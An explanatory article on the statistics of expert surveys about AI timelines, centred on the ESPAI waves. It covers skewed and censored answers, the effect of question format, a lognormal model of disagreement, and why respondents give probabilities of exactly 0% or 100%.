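# Skewed and Capped Answers in Expert Surveys of AI Timelines

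## What does a timeline survey ask, and what do the answers look like?

An AI timeline survey asks people who work on artificial intelligence when machines will reach a stated level of ability. The milestone may be as narrow as folding laundry or as broad as doing every job humans do. Nobody can yet check answers about the broad milestones against events, so the survey measures opinion. Accounts of the results tend to reduce them to a single year, such as 2047, which hides how much the answers vary. Some respondents name dates centuries away, and some give a probability of exactly 0% or exactly 100%.

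The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time.

### Who answers

Each wave goes to researchers who have recently published at leading venues for AI research. In 2016 the venues were NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted replied, or 21%. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second wave as a rerun of the first. It went to authors at the same two conferences and drew 738 respondents.

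For the October 2023 survey, the team widened the pool from two venues to six. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 18,459 of the 20,066 email addresses worked and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The wider pool could itself have shifted the results, so Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two.

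The fourth wave took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations to authors from the same six venues and received 2,052 responses (10%). After the team removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

The respondents know AI research, but Grace and colleagues say that this is a different skill from forecasting. AI Impacts, in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, also asks readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented because those companies publish less and less at the six venues, so this gap in the sample has probably grown.

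The survey software shows each respondent a random selection of the questions, never all of them. This keeps the survey short and lets the team try several wordings of one question on comparable groups. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the main question about human-level machines and 774 answered a related question about jobs, while each of 39 narrower tasks got around 250 estimates. The smaller numbers come from this random selection and hardly at all from people skipping questions. AI Impacts found that, on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

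### What counts as reaching the milestone

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A related question is about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents are to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

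Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption. A country could keep all its lorry drivers for decades after the milestone is reached, because of law, habit or the cost of replacing them. For the 39 narrower tasks, the survey counts a task as feasible once a lab with top-level resources could get a machine to do it in under a year, whether or not any lab would want to.

The dates depend a good deal on definitions like these. In an earlier survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so, as Grace and colleagues pointed out, it should produce earlier dates, other things being equal.

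HLMI and FAOL, by contrast, look like nearly the same event. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat humans at every task should be able, or nearly able, to take over every occupation. Yet respondents put FAOL many decades later than HLMI in every wave. Grace and colleagues do not claim to know why, but they note two differences in how the questions are presented. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". And respondents give a date for FAOL only after estimating dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then thinking of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first may well change their answer.

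### Three points on a curve

A person who is unsure when something will happen can still estimate the probability that it will happen by 2030, by 2050 and so on. Those probabilities, plotted against the year, form a cumulative curve that can only rise or stay level, since an event that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2050. ESPAI asks respondents for three points on this curve, in one of two ways.

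In the fixed-probabilities form, the survey gives probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and respondents estimate in how many years the milestone will be that likely to have been reached. In the fixed-years form, the survey gives the years, and respondents estimate the probability that the milestone will have been reached by then. The years are usually 10, 20 and 50 years after the survey, but for HLMI in 2023 they were 10, 20 and 40. (The paper on the 2016 wave lists 10, 25 and 50.) Respondents are randomly assigned to one form, half to each, and keep it throughout to avoid confusion.

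Take an invented respondent who fills in the fixed-probabilities form in 2023 and answers 5, 20 and 60 years. Her three points are then:

- 10% by 2028
- 50% by 2043
- 90% by 2083

Her answers also imply probabilities for the periods between the dates. She gives a 40% chance that HLMI arrives between 2028 and 2043, and another 40% that it arrives in the much longer period from 2043 to 2083. The last 10% covers every later date and the possibility that HLMI never arrives.

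If she had been assigned the fixed-years form, she could have read her answers off the same curve. With straight lines between her points, she would give about 23% for 10 years ahead (2033), 50% for 20 years (2043) and 70% for 40 years (2063). The two forms are logically equivalent and sample the same curve in different places.

In practice, people's answers depend on the form of the question. In 2023, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 34 years among respondents given the fixed-years form, and after 17 years among those given the fixed-probabilities form. The forms were assigned at random and the groups were large, so a real difference in belief between the groups is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years form gave later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Nobody has established which form is more accurate. For the 2016 wave,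 Grace and colleagues looked for guidance in the forecasting literature, found none that was clear, and averaged over the two forms.

### Medians, means and skew

A few statistical terms come up constantly with this kind of data. To illustrate them, suppose five experts say that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 8, 12, 20, 30 and 80 years, respectively.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, here 20. The mean is the sum divided by the number of answers, 150 / 5 = 30. A percentile generalises the median. The 25th percentile is the value with a quarter of the answers below it and three quarters above. With five answers, the usual convention picks the second, 12, and the 75th percentile is the fourth, 30. The interquartile range is the span between these two values, 12 to 30 years, and holds the middle half of the answers.

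This set has a right skew, or a long tail towards high values. The answer of 80 years raises the mean to 30, which only one of the five experts' answers exceeds. If that expert had said 500 years instead, the mean would have been 114 and the median would still have been 20.

Answers can also be skewed to the left, with the tail pointing towards low values. Suppose another five experts give the probability of HLMI within 40 years as 20%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 100%. The median is 90%, but the single low answer pulls the mean down to 77%. No answer can be more than 10 percentage points above the median, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

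An answer is censored when it shows only that a value lies beyond some limit. Suppose the first five experts had answered 8, 12, 20, 30 and "later than 50". The median is still 20, because the last answer is above the middle whatever its exact value. But the mean can't be calculated. It must be more than 24, which it would be if the last answer were exactly 50, and it has no upper bound. The median can't be calculated either once more than half the answers are censored. If the answers were 8, 12 and three of "later than 50", we would know only that the median is later than 50 years.

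### Uncertainty and disagreement

A wide range in a survey result can come from each expert's own uncertainty about the date or from disagreement between experts.

Suppose five experts on one panel are all very unsure and give the same answer: 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 60% by 2050, 80% by 2070 and 100% by 2100. On a second panel, five experts are each certain of a different one of those dates. The average probability at each of the five dates is the same for both panels, so a reader who sees only the averaged curve cannot tell whether the experts were individually unsure or disagreed with each other.

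ESPAI's headline curve is an average of this sort, so its slope mixes the two spreads. So do the date ranges in the 2016 paper, which run from the year of 25% probability to the year of 75% probability. Grace and colleagues label these ranges as the respondents' uncertainty, but they computed them from the averaged curve, so disagreement between respondents widens them just as personal doubt does.

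Respondents' forecasts varied widely. In 2016, the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 30 years among respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years among those who had been undergraduates in North America. AI Impacts wrote of the 2023 wave that "individuals disagreed a lot". The published charts showed this by drawing a random handful of individual curves as thin lines behind the average, which suggests the range but doesn't measure it. Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) and replaced the thin lines with a shaded band that holds the middle half of the individual curves at each year, so the band's width measures disagreement.

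Charts of the survey also show a confidence interval, which measures how precisely the sample estimates the average and shrinks as more people respond. It is easy to mistake for either spread. The interval is narrower for 2023 than for 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn in their caption that this is because the sample was larger, and that respondents' predictions had not converged.

### The published dates

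For each wave AI Impacts has published the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Wave | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row follows Portfolio, and the other dates come from Grace and colleagues. A few of the numbers appear in slightly different versions. Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 wave. That date comes from Grace (2022), the first report on the wave, which put the 50% point 37 years away. The later paper also says 37 years but gives the date as 2060, without explaining the change. The text of the 2016 paper puts FAOL 122 years away, which would be 2138, but its abstract rounds this to 120, which matches the 2136 in the table. These differences don't affect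 the trend, but they make the one-year move in HLMI from 2061 to 2060 too small to be meaningful.

Between the first wave and the fourth, the forecast time until HLMI fell from 45 years to 18, a drop of 27 years. Eight of those years passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only 19 years earlier. About two-thirds of that shift, 13 years, occurred between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

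To get 2047, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the date where the average crosses 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls this date a "median estimate", and the survey's paper on its 2016 wave uses "median" for the 50% point of its combined curve. That use is correct, because the 50% point is the median of a probability distribution over dates. But the wording makes it easy to mistake 2047 for the median respondent's answer, which is the middle date when all the individual 50% dates are put in order. With answers as skewed as these, the two dates can be years apart.

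## Why do some questions give a long right tail and others a long left tail?

The direction of the tail depends mainly on the kind of number respondents give. Answers in years nearly always have a long right tail. Answers in probabilities have a long right tail when the question is about an early year and a long left tail when it is about a late one. Both patterns would appear even if all respondents reasoned alike and differed only in how soon they expected the milestone.

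### Years have a floor but no ceiling

The table shows the 2023 answers in the fixed-probabilities form, before any curve-fitting. They come from Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts. The middle 70% of the answers lie between the 15th and 85th percentiles.

| Years until a... | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2 | 5 | 20 | 41.2 |
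| 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 | about 1,310 |
| 90% chance of HLMI | 15 | 50 | 100 | about 457,000 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 10 | 40 | 100 | about 508,000 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 | about 784,000 |
| 90% chance of FAOL | 35 | 100 | 500 | about 1.01 million |

In the row for a 50% chance of HLMI, the 15th percentile is 13 years below the median and the 85th percentile is 30 years above it. For FAOL, the distances are 50 and 130 years. In all six rows, the 85th percentile is farther from the median than the 15th.

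Respondents can't sensibly say that HLMI will arrive in less than zero years. With a median answer of 20 years, someone who expects HLMI sooner can be at most 20 years below the median, while someone who expects it later can say 50 years, 500 or 5 million.

People also seem to think about distant dates in multiples. Someone whose best guess is 20 years may find 10 and 40 about equally plausible, although 10 is only ten years off and 40 is twenty. These three numbers are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and most of the skew in the 50% answers disappears on that scale. For HLMI, the median is 2.9 times the 15th percentile, and the 85th percentile is 2.5 times the median. For FAOL, the two ratios are 3.5 and 2.9, so both sets of answers are skewed slightly to the left on the logarithmic scale.

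The 10% and 90% answers are less even. For a 10% chance of HLMI, the ratios are 2.5 below the median and 4 above, while for a 90% chance they are 3.3 and 2. This is probably in part because people choose round numbers. Of the 18 percentiles in the table, 16 are multiples of five, and if most people answer either 50 or 100, a percentile is unlikely to be 80.

The most extreme answers are still skewed to the right on a logarithmic scale. An answer of 100 million years is 22 doublings above the HLMI median of 20 years, while an answer of one year is just over four halvings below it.

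### Why the mean number of years is useless

A handful of answers pulled all six means above the 85th percentile and made four of them longer than our species has existed. Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" instead of a number, and Grace and colleagues replaced those words with 100,000,000 years.

For HLMI, 875 people answered in this form. Four answers of 100 million years add up to 400 million, and dividing that by 875 gives 457,143. This matches the mean in the 90% row to three digits, so the other 871 answers contribute almost nothing to it.

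The same explanation works for FAOL, though less exactly. The question had 774 respondents across both forms, so about 387 would have answered in years. If the three rows had two, three and four answers of "never", the means would be about 517,000, 775,000 and 1.03 million, close to the actual 508,000, 784,000 and 1.01 million. These counts are inferred from the means, but another explanation for such a close match seems unlikely.

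A single "never" would have pushed the mean for a 50% chance of HLMI above 114,000 years, so the actual mean of 1,310 years must have another cause. The 875 answers in that row add up to roughly 1.15 million years, and one answer of "a million years" would account for 1,143 of the 1,310.

The mean mostly reflects how many people wrote "never" and what number the survey team put in its place. If the team had chosen a billion years, the 90% mean for HLMI would have been about 4.6 million years. For the 2022 wave, the team instead replaced "never" with the largest number any other respondent had given, so the means of the two waves aren't comparable. Grace and colleagues say that their results were insensitive to the value they chose. That is plausible for the combined forecasts, which average the probabilities at each year. The median number of years is just as insensitive.

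When Grace and colleagues needed to compare answers in years, they used a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers before averaging. This gives sensible results from the same kind of answers that give an ordinary mean of 784,000. Between 2022 and 2023, the trimmed mean for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4), and for FAOL it fell by 37.5 years (13 to 62).

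Another data-cleaning step has the opposite effect, slightly shortening the tail. Some respondents typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, so the team subtracted 2023 from any entry between 2000 and 3000. An answer that meant 2,500 years would have been recorded as 477. This makes no practical difference to the median.

Ordinary means mislead even when respondents can't answer "never". *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey that asked AI researchers and members of the public when AI systems would have subjective experiences. Its fixed-probabilities form had no option for "never". Both groups gave a median year of 2050 for a 50% likelihood, but the mean was 2101 among researchers and 2179 among the public. Someone comparing the means would conclude that the public expects such systems 78 years later than researchers do, but that gap comes from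 the tails. The standard deviation, which is sensitive to extreme answers, was 207 years for researchers and 463 for the public.

### Probabilities have a floor and a ceiling

The other half of the ESPAI respondents got the fixed-years form and answered with probabilities. Adamczewski's tables for AI Impacts give these raw results:

| Probability of... | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
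|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% | 18.3% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% | 34.7% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% | 54.6% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% | 6.0% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% | 12.3% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% | 24.7% |

These means are usable because no single answer can exceed 100%. Each is above its median, which is a sign of right skew. The skew is strong for FAOL, where the median answer is only 10% even at 50 years, so answers below it have little room to spread. For HLMI, the skew shrinks at longer horizons. At 10 years, the 85th percentile is 40 points above the median and the 15th is only 10 points below it, but at 40 years the distances are 45 and 40 points.

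None of these medians is above 50%. To see the tail change sides, we need a milestone that respondents expect sooner. Adamczewski uses the question about retail salespeople. In its fixed-years form, respondents give the probability that machines could fully take over the job by 2033, 2043 and 2073.

- For 2033 the answers have a right skew, with most of them low and a tail of high ones.
- For 2043 they spread over almost the whole scale. The median is 50%, the middle half runs from 30% to 90%, and the middle 70% runs from 10% to 98%.
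- For 2073 the skew is to the left. The median is 90%, and more than a quarter of respondents answered exactly 100%, some of them perhaps by rounding.

For 2073 the median is 90%, so an answer can be at most 10 points above it but up to 90 points below it. The ceiling therefore limits the spread above the median, as the floor limited the spread below it for 2033. Each respondent answered for all three years, so the change can't come from asking different people.

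*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports the same reversal on a different subject. Researchers' estimates of the probability that AI systems already had subjective experience in 2024 had a median of 1% and a mean of 12%. For 2034 the median was 25% and the mean 34%. For 2100 the median was 70% and the mean 61%, so the long tail had moved to the low side.

### A model that reproduces the reversal

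The following model is an illustration. It uses invented respondents and is not a fit to the survey.

Suppose five people think a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 years respectively. Suppose also that they are equally unsure in terms of ratios, so that each thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the true time is between half and twice her own estimate. Their probabilities are as follows.

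| Her 50% date | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10 years | 50% | 83% | 99% |
| 20 years | 17% | 50% | 90% |
| 40 years | 3% | 17% | 62% |
| 80 years | 0.2% | 3% | 26% |

In the 10-year column, the two pessimists' answers are close together just above zero, while the two optimists' answers reach 50% and 83%, which gives a right skew. In the 50-year column, the optimists' answers are close together just below 100%, while the pessimists' answers are as low as 62% and 26%, which gives a left skew. At 20 years the answers are symmetric around 50%. The skew changes even though the five people hold the same views throughout, because doubling the number of years raises a person's answer by 33 points in the middle of the probability scale but by only two or three points near its ends.

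To extend this to a large group, let each respondent's belief about the date be lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the date follows a bell curve. Call her own 50% date m and the standard deviation of her bell curve σ (sigma), which measures how unsure she is. Her probability that the milestone arrives within t years is

p = Φ( ln(t/m) / σ )

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ is the standard normal cumulative function, which turns a number of standard deviations into the share of a bell curve below that point. Respondents also differ from each other. Let their 50% dates be lognormal too, with a group median of M years and a standard deviation of s on the logarithmic scale, so that s measures disagreement.

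If M is 20 years and σ and s are both 0.715, the middle respondent gives 50% at 20 years and 90% at 50 years, the same as the median answers about retail salespeople. A standard deviation of 0.715 corresponds to a factor of about two, as it did for the five invented people.

A quarter of the group then have a 50% date later than 32.4 years, and a quarter have one earlier than 12.3. For the person at 32.4 years, the probability within 10 years is Φ(ln(10/32.4)/0.715), or Φ(−1.64), which is 5%. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

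| Years ahead | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 17% | 38% |
| 20 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 50 | 73% | 90% | 97.5% |

At 10 years, the upper quartile is 21 points above the median and the lower quartile is 12 points below it. At 50 years, those distances are 7.5 and 17 points, respectively. The skew changes from right to left at the year when the median answer reaches 50%, which is M in the model.

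This fits the raw tables. The retail medians cross 50% in 2043, between the year with a right skew and the year with a left skew. The FAOL medians never get near 50% in the fixed-years form, and all three sets of answers have a right skew. The same group of experts can produce a tail of high or low probabilities depending on the year in the question, so neither tail is evidence of a few unusually excitable experts or stubborn sceptics.

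### When answers pile up at both ends

When σ and s are equal, the model spreads the answers at 20 years evenly, with a tenth of the group in each tenth of the scale, from 0–10% to 90–100%. That shape depends a great deal on the balance between personal doubt and disagreement. This table shows the share of respondents in three parts of the scale at the group's median date.

| Disagreement (s) compared with personal doubt (σ) | Below 10% | Between 40% and 60% | Above 90% |
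|---|---|---|---|
| half as large | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% |
| equal | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| twice as large | 26% | 10% | 26% |
| three times as large | 33% | 7% | 33% |

When people are unsure and roughly agree, most answers are near the middle. When each person is fairly sure of a date but the dates are far apart, most people think the milestone will almost certainly have happened by a given year or almost certainly will not have, so a histogram of their answers is U-shaped.

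The raw answers in years give a rough estimate of both spreads. The gap between the 85th and 15th percentiles of the 50% answers measures disagreement. On a bell curve these two points are 2.07 standard deviations apart. For FAOL they are 200 and 20 years, a ratio of 10, so s is ln(10)/2.07, or about 1.11. For HLMI they are 50 and 7 years, so s is about 0.95.

Personal doubt can be estimated from the median answers to the 10% and 90% questions, which would be 2.56 standard deviations apart for one person. For FAOL, these medians are 40 and 100 years, so σ is ln(2.5)/2.56, or about 0.36. For HLMI, they are 5 and 50 years, so σ is about 0.90. This second method is cruder because the median 10% answer and the median 90% answer may come from different people.

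By this estimate, disagreement among experts is about three times as large as each expert's own uncertainty for FAOL, and the two are nearly equal for HLMI. The model therefore predicts a clear U shape for FAOL around the middle date and a fairly flat spread for HLMI.

Adamczewski's histograms for AI Impacts show something close to this. He fitted a curve to each respondent's three points and counted how many curves had reached each probability by a given year. For FAOL in 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the curves are close to zero and a minority trail off to the right. For 2080 and 2100, the curves form two big clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. By 2200 the median has overtaken the mean, and in 2500 most of the curves are near certainty, with a substantial tail to the left. The HLMI histograms go through the same sequence, but they are less skewed and never show two strong clusters.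 The timing also roughly fits, since the median FAOL answer of 70 years corresponds to 2093.

Adamczewski describes opinion on FAOL in 2080 and 2100 as "extremely polarised", which is a fair description of the probabilities. The model produces the same two clusters from a single continuous spread of dates with most people in the middle, so the clusters don't show that researchers belong to two schools, one that expects full automation this century and one that doesn't, with few people in between. A respondent who puts FAOL in 2070 and is sure to within 15 years lands in the upper cluster for 2100, and one who puts it in 2130 with the same confidence lands in the lower one. If they were asked for dates instead, their answers would look moderate and close together.

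### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is the effect of the question's form, which also appears in the raw answers. In the fixed-probabilities form, the median answer for when HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving is 20 years ahead. In the fixed-years form, the median probability at 20 years is only 30%, and it takes 40 years to reach 50%. For retail salespeople, the median answer in the fixed-years form is a 50% chance by 2043, but about 85% of respondents to the fixed-probabilities form gave that date or an earlier one.

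No single value of M fits both halves of the sample. The histograms pool the two forms, so the gap between the forms adds to the apparent disagreement and may make the FAOL clusters look further apart than people's opinions are.

Wording seems to affect how sure people sound as well as which dates they give. HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event, yet the estimate of personal doubt is 0.90 for HLMI and 0.36 for FAOL. The difference is much smaller in years: the median 10% and 90% answers are 45 years apart for HLMI and 60 years apart for FAOL. Perhaps respondents choose a starting date and then add decades to it. A late first answer would then automatically look confident on a logarithmic scale. That would conflict with the lognormal model, which assumes that people think in multiples throughout. It would also mean that part of the U shape for FAOL comes from the way people fill in the form.

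The model also assumes one bell curve of 50% dates, so it can't represent separate camps of opinion. Some camps clearly exist. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, but that difference is too small to split the sample in two when the middle 70% of the answers given in years runs from 7 to 50. Time spent in the field and number of citations had no significant effect on the HLMI forecasts, so any distinct schools of thought about HLMI don't follow seniority.

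A better explanation may be the group that thinks full automation will take many centuries or never happen. With the FAOL values estimated above, the model's average probability is about 22% in 2051, close to the 20% on the survey's published average curve. For 2843, the model gives 98%, but the published curve has only reached 80%. The real answers therefore have a much heavier late tail than one bell curve allows. Some of that weight may come from people who believe machines will never be able to do certain jobs. Some probably comes from the respondents, at least 15% of those given the fixed-years form, who answered 0% even for 50 years ahead. Their answers are compatible with full automation in 2100, in 2900 or never.

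Finally, the model always gives a symmetric spread at the group's median date, but the middle half of the retail answers for 2043 runs from 20 points below the median to 40 points above it. The model also can't produce an answer of 100%, because a lognormal curve approaches 100% without reaching it, yet more than a quarter of respondents gave that answer for 2073.

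## What does an answer of 100% mean?

More than a quarter of the ESPAI respondents with the fixed-years form gave a probability of exactly 100% that machines could take over retail sales by 2073. Answers of exactly 0% were even more common for full automation of labor within ten years. The median for that question was 0%, which means at least half of the people who answered it said 0%.

Taken literally, an answer of 100% is a very strong claim. The retail question, unlike the one about HLMI, comes without the assumption that science continues undisrupted, so a literal 100% rules out even a war or a worldwide ban that stops AI research until 2073. Hardly anyone can have meant that. Most people who typed 100 probably ignored such disasters, and they could still have meant quite different things:

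| Reading | "100% by 2073" | "0% by 2033" |
|---|---|---|
| Real certainty | It can't fail to happen | It can't happen by then |
| Rounding | 97% or 99%, given as a round number | 1% or 2%, given as a round number |
| Already met | Machines can do this today | No counterpart |
| Loose speech | "Yes, surely" | "No, surely not" |
| Inattention | A number typed without much thought | The same |

### Rounding would be enough

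The lognormal model of the previous section never produces a belief of 100%, but it produces many just below that. Suppose that personal doubt and disagreement are equally large (σ = s) and that the median answer for a given year is 90%, as it was for retail sales in 2073.

A probability of 90% corresponds to a point 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of a bell curve, and 97.5% corresponds to 1.96. When σ = s, the respondents' points on this scale follow a bell curve centred on 1.28 with a standard deviation of 1. The 25% of respondents who are more than 1.96 − 1.28 = 0.68 standard deviations above that centre hold probabilities above 97.5%. If everyone rounds to the nearest 5%, a quarter of the answers are 100% even though nobody is certain.

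The share of answers at 100% depends on how coarsely people round and on the balance between disagreement and doubt. The table gives this share for a median belief of 90%.

| Disagreement (s) compared with personal doubt (σ) | Rounding to nearest 1% | Nearest 5% | Nearest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| half as large | 0.5% | 9% | 23% |
| equal | 10% | 25% | 36% |
| twice as large | 26% | 37% | 43% |

The retail answers for 2043 give some idea of which row applies. Their 85th percentile was 98%. With σ = s the model gives 85%, and disagreement has to be about twice as large as doubt for it to give 98%. The 15th percentile of the same answers was 10%, which implies a ratio of only about 1.2. If the higher ratio is right for the optimists, who are the ones likely to type 100, then rounding to the nearest whole percent would already give about a quarter.

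The same calculation applies to answers of 0%. The median answer for HLMI within ten years was 10%, and doubt and disagreement about HLMI were roughly equal, so rounding to the nearest 5% should turn about a quarter of the answers into 0%. At least 15% of the actual answers were 0%. For FAOL within ten years, the rough values estimated earlier put 87% of respondents below 2.5%, which is more than enough to account for the half or more who answered 0%.

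So rounding alone could explain the endpoint answers, but we can't tell from a histogram whether it does, because 99% rounded up looks the same as real certainty. Some of the raw numbers are evidence against coarse rounding. The median answer for FAOL within 20 years was 2%, and the 15th percentile for HLMI within 20 years was 4%. These figures, and the 98% for retail sales, suggest that a fair number of respondents used single percentage points near the ends of the scale. A respondent who does that and types 100 probably means more than 97.5%.

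### How people use a percentage scale

Economists have been collecting probabilities in household surveys since the early 1990s, and their respondents round heavily too. Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski used a format close to ESPAI's fixed-years question, asking people for the chance that a quantity, such as next year's income, would exceed each of several thresholds. In 1997 they reported that most respondents rounded to the nearest 5% and did not use only 0, 50 and 100.

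Much more data come from the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews older Americans every two years. Manski and Francesca Molinari (2010) compared each person's answers across all the probability questions in the 2006 wave and found that people round to very different degrees. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) extended this analysis to seven waves between 2002 and 2014, with about 16,000 to 20,000 people per wave and an average of 107 answers per person.

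The share of endpoint answers varied enormously from question to question:

| Chance of... | Answered 0% or 100% | Answered 50% |
|---|---|---|
| leaving any inheritance | 76% | 5% |
| working for pay in the future | 67% | 6% |
| moving to a nursing home | 43% | 12% |
| living to 75 | 20% | 22% |
| Social Security becoming worse within ten years | 20% | 21% |
| a US economic depression within ten years | 15% | 23% |
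| mutual funds rising by next year | 9% | 25% |

People mostly gave endpoint answers (0% or 100%) when they knew their own plans or could control the outcome. On general economic conditions, which no respondent controls, between 8% and 22% of answers were endpoints. Questions about AI milestones resemble those economic questions, yet experts gave endpoint answers to some of them far more often. This may be because the milestones were further from even odds. In 2023, full automation seemed more remote to most respondents than a rise in the stock market ever is.

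About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the opposite. This matches the answers of 2%, 4% and 98% in the ESPAI data. The extra precision near the ends makes sense, since a 5% chance is five times as large as a 1% chance, while a 55% chance is only slightly larger than a 51% chance.

Giustinelli and colleagues use people's rounding habits to turn each answer into a range. For example, a person might answer questions about her finances with 5%, 30%, 60% and 85%. These are multiples of 5 near the ends and multiples of 10 in the middle, so the researchers assume that she rounds at least that finely in each region. Her 60% then means anything from 55% to 65%, and a 100% from her would mean 97.5% or more. For someone who only ever says 0, 50 or 100, 100% could mean anything from 75% upwards. The ranges can be wrong, because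 a person may round one answer more coarsely than the others, but they require weaker assumptions than taking every number at face value.

The same method should work on ESPAI. Each respondent with the fixed-years form gave three probabilities for each of four narrow tasks, so there are twelve numbers from which to infer how that person rounds. The answers are in the source data that AI Impacts released with Adamczewski's code.

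### Knowing, or having seen it done

Some people answer 100% because they know the event will happen. *The informational content of subjective expectations for health service use* asked participants to use a slider to give the chance that they would visit various health services in the next 12 months. About 24% were certain that they would see a dentist, and 6% were certain that they would go into hospital. According to the study, this is unsurprising because hospitals schedule many admissions in advance and many people see a dentist regularly.

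Nobody knows when full automation will happen, but a researcher may well have seen a machine do one of the narrower tasks in ESPAI. For the later waves, Grace and colleagues kept all the tasks from 2016, including any they would have judged already achieved. The 2023 list included transcribing speech, reading text aloud and writing a good high-school history essay. If a respondent believes that a lab can already do a task, the right answer in the fixed-years form is 100% for every year.

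Someone who answers 100% because they think machines can already do a task should, if consistent, answer 100% for every year asked about. This pattern must be rare in the retail answers. Most probabilities for 2033 were low, so few of the people who answered 100% for 2073 can have thought that machines could already do the job. For the old narrow tasks, this belief could explain a large share of the endpoint answers.

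Respondents as a group were slow to say that AI could already do a task. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks from the 2016 survey with those in later waves, and for 15 of them the forecast date had moved later. If most respondents had thought AI could already do those tasks, the dates would have fallen to the year of the survey or earlier. Respondents may have applied a stricter standard than the one used in news headlines, or they may have taken a question about the future as a hint that AI could not yet do the task.

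### Loose speech and careless typing

A percentage can also stand for a phrase. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin proposed in 1999 that some people say 50% when they mean "I don't know". In the Health and Retirement Study, a third of the answers to a question about whether the stock market would rise within a year were exactly 50%. In ESPAI, the median answers for HLMI within 40 years and for retail sales by 2043 were also exactly 50%, and some of the answers behind them may have meant "I don't know".

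Lee Lillard and Robert Willis suggested an explanation for why people favour answers of 0, 50 and 100%. In their account, people have a range of possible probabilities in mind for an event, and they report whichever of those three numbers is closest to the probability they think most likely. Someone who thinks the chance is most likely around 85%, but might be 60% or 99%, would then say 100%. Her answer means "yes, surely", and we learn little from it about whether she would say 85% or 99% if pressed.

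Few people answer like this all the time. Across all the questions in a survey wave, Giustinelli and colleagues found that 2% to 3% of respondents gave only 0% and 100%, and another 2% to 4% gave only 0%, 50% and 100%. AI researchers might do this even less, since they use numbers at work. But a person who gives careful percentages elsewhere can still answer 100% when a deadline is 50 years away and the answer seems obvious.

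Answers from the other half of the ESPAI sample, who got the fixed-probabilities form and could not type 100, suggest that many of those answers reflect strong beliefs. According to AI Impacts, the 85th percentile of their dates for a 90% chance of automated retail sales was well before 2073. To be consistent, more than 85% of that group would therefore have to give 2073 a probability of at least 90%. The fixed-probabilities form generally produces earlier dates, so this result can't be applied directly to the people who typed 100, but it is quite plausible that a large group held beliefs in the high nineties.

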